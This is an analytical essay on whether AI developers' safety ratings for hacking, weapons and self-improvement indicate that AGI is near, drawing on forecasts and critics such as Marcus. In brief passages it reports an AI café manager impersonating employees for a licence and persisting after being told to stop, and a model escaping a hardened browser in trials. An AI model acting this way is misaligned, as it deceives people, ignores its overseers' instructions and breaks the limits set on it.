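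Developers can also separate hacking skill from general ability. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, matched or beat Claude Mythos 5 on many tests. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, it was weaker at hacking and on biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. In Anthropic's September card, Mythos 5.1 likewise scores well ahead of Opus 5 on almost every hacking test. By contrast, OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models have similar hacking results but different ratings for self-improvement.

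A hacking rating is a poor measure of general ability, whether it is high or low. For example, a developer could build a model close to AGI and keep its hacking rating low by leaving out some of the training.

Hacking is also a skill that current training methods improve fastest. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded on 3 July, Rob Wiblin (2026) explains that models learn fastest where a computer can check each attempt, so that training can reinforce whatever worked. His main example is coding, but an exploit is just as easy to check because it either works or doesn't. Business strategy is harder to check, because the head of a company may wait years to learn whether a strategy was right, or may never find out.

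A calculation with invented figures shows how little a rating can change a legislator's estimate. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. Suppose also that a Critical hacking rating in 2026 was 90% likely if AGI is that close and 60% likely if it isn't, since companies train models heavily on coding in either case. The chance that AGI is close and a model gets the rating is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance that AGI isn't close and a model gets the rating is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The first is 27% of the total, so the rating should raise the legislator's estimate from 20% to 27%. The rating would be decisive only if the legislator believed that a model was very unlikely to reach Critical in hacking unless AGI was close.

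### How fast models cross the thresholds

Of the three warnings that developers issued in early 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's led to designations about three months later. Google DeepMind's warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro did not lead to one in that time. This record is still a good reason to take the next such warning seriously.

The two successes are less impressive as forecasts of AI progress because each company was predicting its own decision. Anthropic knew what it was training, had written the rule and would apply it itself. Both designations were also precautionary. The warnings covered only the next one or two models, and a good record over three months is little help in judging a claim about AGI that spans years.

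The hacking ratings are better evidence of the speed of progress. OpenAI's rating rose from High in February 2026 to Critical in September, a little under seven months later. The February rating was precautionary, but if GPT-5.3-Codex had not really reached High, then a later model did, and the true interval was shorter.

Ratings in biology have barely changed. OpenAI first applied High to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same rating sixteen months later. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons, and the next month it treated Opus 5 as having only the lower CB-1 level. OpenAI's framework doesn't make the steps between ratings equal, so the step from High to Critical may be larger in biology than in hacking. Still, a speaker who presents the seven months as the speed of AI in general is generalizing from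 the fastest area.

Broader measures give a better idea of the overall speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from about 40 benchmarks. According to Wiblin, it has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than it did between 2022 and 2024, though other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration.

Wiblin also looked at Anthropic's own version of the index, on which Mythos Preview gained about six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months the rate returned to normal, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. He suspects that the jump came from the model's unusual size, and he expects similar jumps whenever a company trains a new largest-ever model. These results are good evidence that AI is advancing quickly, and they don't depend on anyone's safety tiers.

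### How much is left to learn

One of the developers' own thresholds, the automation of AI research, bears directly on how close AGI is. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had not crossed this threshold and was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". In the same card, Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, a rating that a campaigner might present as a sign of AGI.

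Four months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, which is better evidence that AGI is near than any rating for weapons or hacking. But High is below the Critical level, which requires fully automated research.

Anthropic's figures on its own research are similarly mixed. According to Wiblin, Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where the company's researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. AI models judged whether the suggestions were better. Wiblin adds that even a fully automated staff would need computer chips to run experiments, and a shortage could limit how much progress speeds up.

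AI systems get their weakest results on messy work with slow feedback. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs made an AI the manager. The AI got through Swedish bureaucracy, signed up an electricity supplier and managed two baristas. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol license. When the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, though most new cafés run by people fail too.

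On AA-Briefcase, a test that imitates a month of office work, the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. Models are improving at such work, but Wiblin found no measurement that shows whether they are catching up to their performance on tidier tasks. His evidence is also somewhat old, since it predates GPT-6 Astra. Still, it shows that in mid-2026 a company could sell models that were good enough at hacking to alarm governments yet unable to run a café.

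### What the forecasters did

If forecasters had seen the designations as convincing signs that AGI was near, they should have predicted earlier dates for it. About 1,800 people have made predictions on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus. "Weakly general" AI is a lower bar than AGI, and a second question covers the first "general" system. The table gives the median forecast as of four dates.

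| Date of the forecast | First weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | Not available |
| 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved fourteen months later, even though OpenAI first rated a model High for hacking risk and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in that period. Forecasters put the milestone two years away in both November 2025 and June 2026. An opponent of regulation could have cited these figures in June as proof that people who study the question had seen the designations and had not been persuaded by them.

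By October that argument no longer held. The median forecast had moved more than nine months earlier, and the date for general AI more than two years earlier. Metaculus forecasters now gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived before 23 September 2026, a date already past, so they evidently saw a fair chance that an existing system would turn out to qualify.

Neither the earlier forecasts nor the October ones show whether a designation is evidence that AGI is near, because a median date summarizes what people think about all the evidence at once. A designation might have made forecasters slightly more confident that AGI was near while other news made them less so, and many may have ignored safety ratings. The Hugging Face breach, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores and the Critical rating came within a few weeks of each other in the summer of 2026, so the median can't show which of them affected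 the forecasts. The range of opinion also remained wide, with the middle half of the October forecast for general AI running from March 2028 to October 2036.

Forecasters can also agree about the evidence but disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone may expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades off. Two people could likewise accept every safety designation as accurate and still disagree about whether AGI is near.

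Individual forecasters' dates show the same swings. FutureSearch compared the published dates of well-known forecasters and found that only one moved their date earlier during 2025, the year of the first ASL-3 and High designations. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a date moved it earlier. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged AGI before 2029 substantially less likely than before, because AI had advanced only somewhat faster in 2025 than in earlier years, despite good arguments for expecting a leap.

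### Marcus on Mythos

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about large language models, attacked the alarm over Mythos twice in the spring of 2026. The day after Anthropic's announcement in April, he objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement* that the test had been easier than real life because sandboxing was off. Sandboxing confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over can't reach the rest of the computer. Marcus added that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors.

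Cal Newport made the last point in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* using benchmark scores. He described Mythos's score of 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, up from 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, as solid incremental progress. Measured by failures, the share of tasks failed fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. That makes the same result look more dramatic, but neither description has much to do with AGI.

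The objection about sandboxing was fair in April, but it was out of date within five months, after Astra broke out of a hardened browser in OpenAI's trials.

METR, a nonprofit, graphs the "time horizons" of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's estimate for Mythos was at least sixteen hours, and some commentators panicked. In May Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low standard, that the tasks are all software development, and that reliability has always been the main problem with this kind of AI. He thought that much of the recent gain had come from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, which work best in coding and mathematics. He added that Mythos wasn't far above the existing trend on broader measures.

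These are strong objections to the AGI claim. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier but still far short of sixteen hours. METR's own rule of thumb, as Wiblin reports it, is that a model completes a third of the tasks at its 50% level every time, a third some of the time and a third never, which is too unreliable to replace a company's engineers.

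Reliability matters much less to an attacker than to an employer, because an attacker can try again after a failure and may need to succeed only once. Mythos Preview completed AISI's first simulated network in just 3 of 10 attempts, a success rate that would be terrible for an employee but is still worrying in an attacker. Marcus's best argument against the AGI claim therefore does little to weaken the danger claim.

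He also warned against assuming that a trend will continue indefinitely. A baby may double in weight within months, he wrote, but it doesn't keep doubling until it leaves for college. He is right that the doubling must end, but nobody knows when. If time horizons kept doubling every four months for one more year, the sixteen hours would become 128, more than three weeks of full-time work. That would greatly increase the danger from hacking, even if progress then stopped well short of AGI.

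Marcus also denied that Mythos was a giant step towards general intelligence, noting that it was no better at biology than the previous model. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi agreed that Mythos obviously fell short of AGI if that means beating most people at all cognitive tasks, but replied that Anthropic had never claimed otherwise and that the model was "substantially closer". Both can be right, because an uneven model may be closer to AGI than its predecessor even though its strongest skill is a bad measure of how close it is.

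### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most influential skeptical account in the policy debate is older than any of the designations. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published five weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3, proposes treating AI like electricity or the internet. The two computer scientists accept that such technologies can transform societies, but they reject treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They describe present AI, make a prediction about the foreseeable future and advise on how to respond.

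"AI as Normal Technology" advises governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty about AI and to prepare for catastrophic risks mainly by building resilience. It argues that drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In an interview with Persuasion, Narayanan linked his disagreement with many other commentators to their claims that the transformation will take only a year or two, because such a short timetable affects whether the usual policy tools would work.

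According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor object only to AI safety laws they consider too aggressive, citing the California bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Their argument doesn't apply to laws on harms that current or soon-to-arrive AI can cause, such as misinformation and lost jobs.

A Critical rating for hacking is compatible with the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity. Electricity can kill people, and countries have wiring codes to reduce that risk, but the danger isn't evidence that electricity will become superintelligent. Someone who accepts the essay's view could therefore treat OpenAI's finding on Astra as a reason to strengthen networks, and perhaps to require tests, without changing their mind about superintelligence. The essay's prediction is more likely to be proven wrong than its advice. If AI research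 became largely automatic and sped up sharply, the comparison with electricity would fail, and the ratings for self-improvement are the place to look for early signs of that.

The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the comparison has already failed, because AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. She still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but for nearly the opposite reasons. Because AI is not normal, she writes, the United States and its allies must not slow their defenses while their adversaries improve their attacks. President Trump has argued similarly for winning the race for "super intelligence", whereas Bernie Sanders fears the same technology and wants to ban it. Even if politicians agreed that AGI was near, they would apparently still disagree about rules.

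### A case for rules without AGI

A legislator can support rules on dangerous AI capabilities without believing that AGI is near. The July 2025 version of SB 53, for example, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through any of four capabilities: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human involvement, and escaping human control.

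According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the federal government's change of course in June 2026 also came from a specific danger, Mythos's hacking skill. Even Marcus, who felt "played" by Anthropic's announcement, wrote that the demonstration proved the need to get "our regulatory and technical house in order".

An argument based on danger can still rest on weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, and may leave people unprotected if they wait. This dilemma is less severe for hacking, where outside tests and a real break-in support the companies' warnings, than for biology, where the best public trial found that AI gave beginners little help. The evidence on hacking justifies mandatory tests and incident reports now, while the evidence on biology mainly justifies disclosure,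 more trials and safeguards that cost little.

Some proposals need evidence of more than a specific danger. For example, a hacking rating can't justify the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Greg Casar proposed. The ban's supporters have to argue about where AI is heading, and broad measures of ability would be better evidence for that.

A law can set duties for abilities that no model has yet, as OpenAI's framework does with its Critical level for self-improvement. People who expect AGI soon may object that a law about today's dangers will be out of date before it takes effect, and duties like these would address that concern. Legislators can prepare for much more powerful systems without predicting when they will arrive, and they wouldn't have to defend the law again each time forecasters moved the date of AGI by a year.
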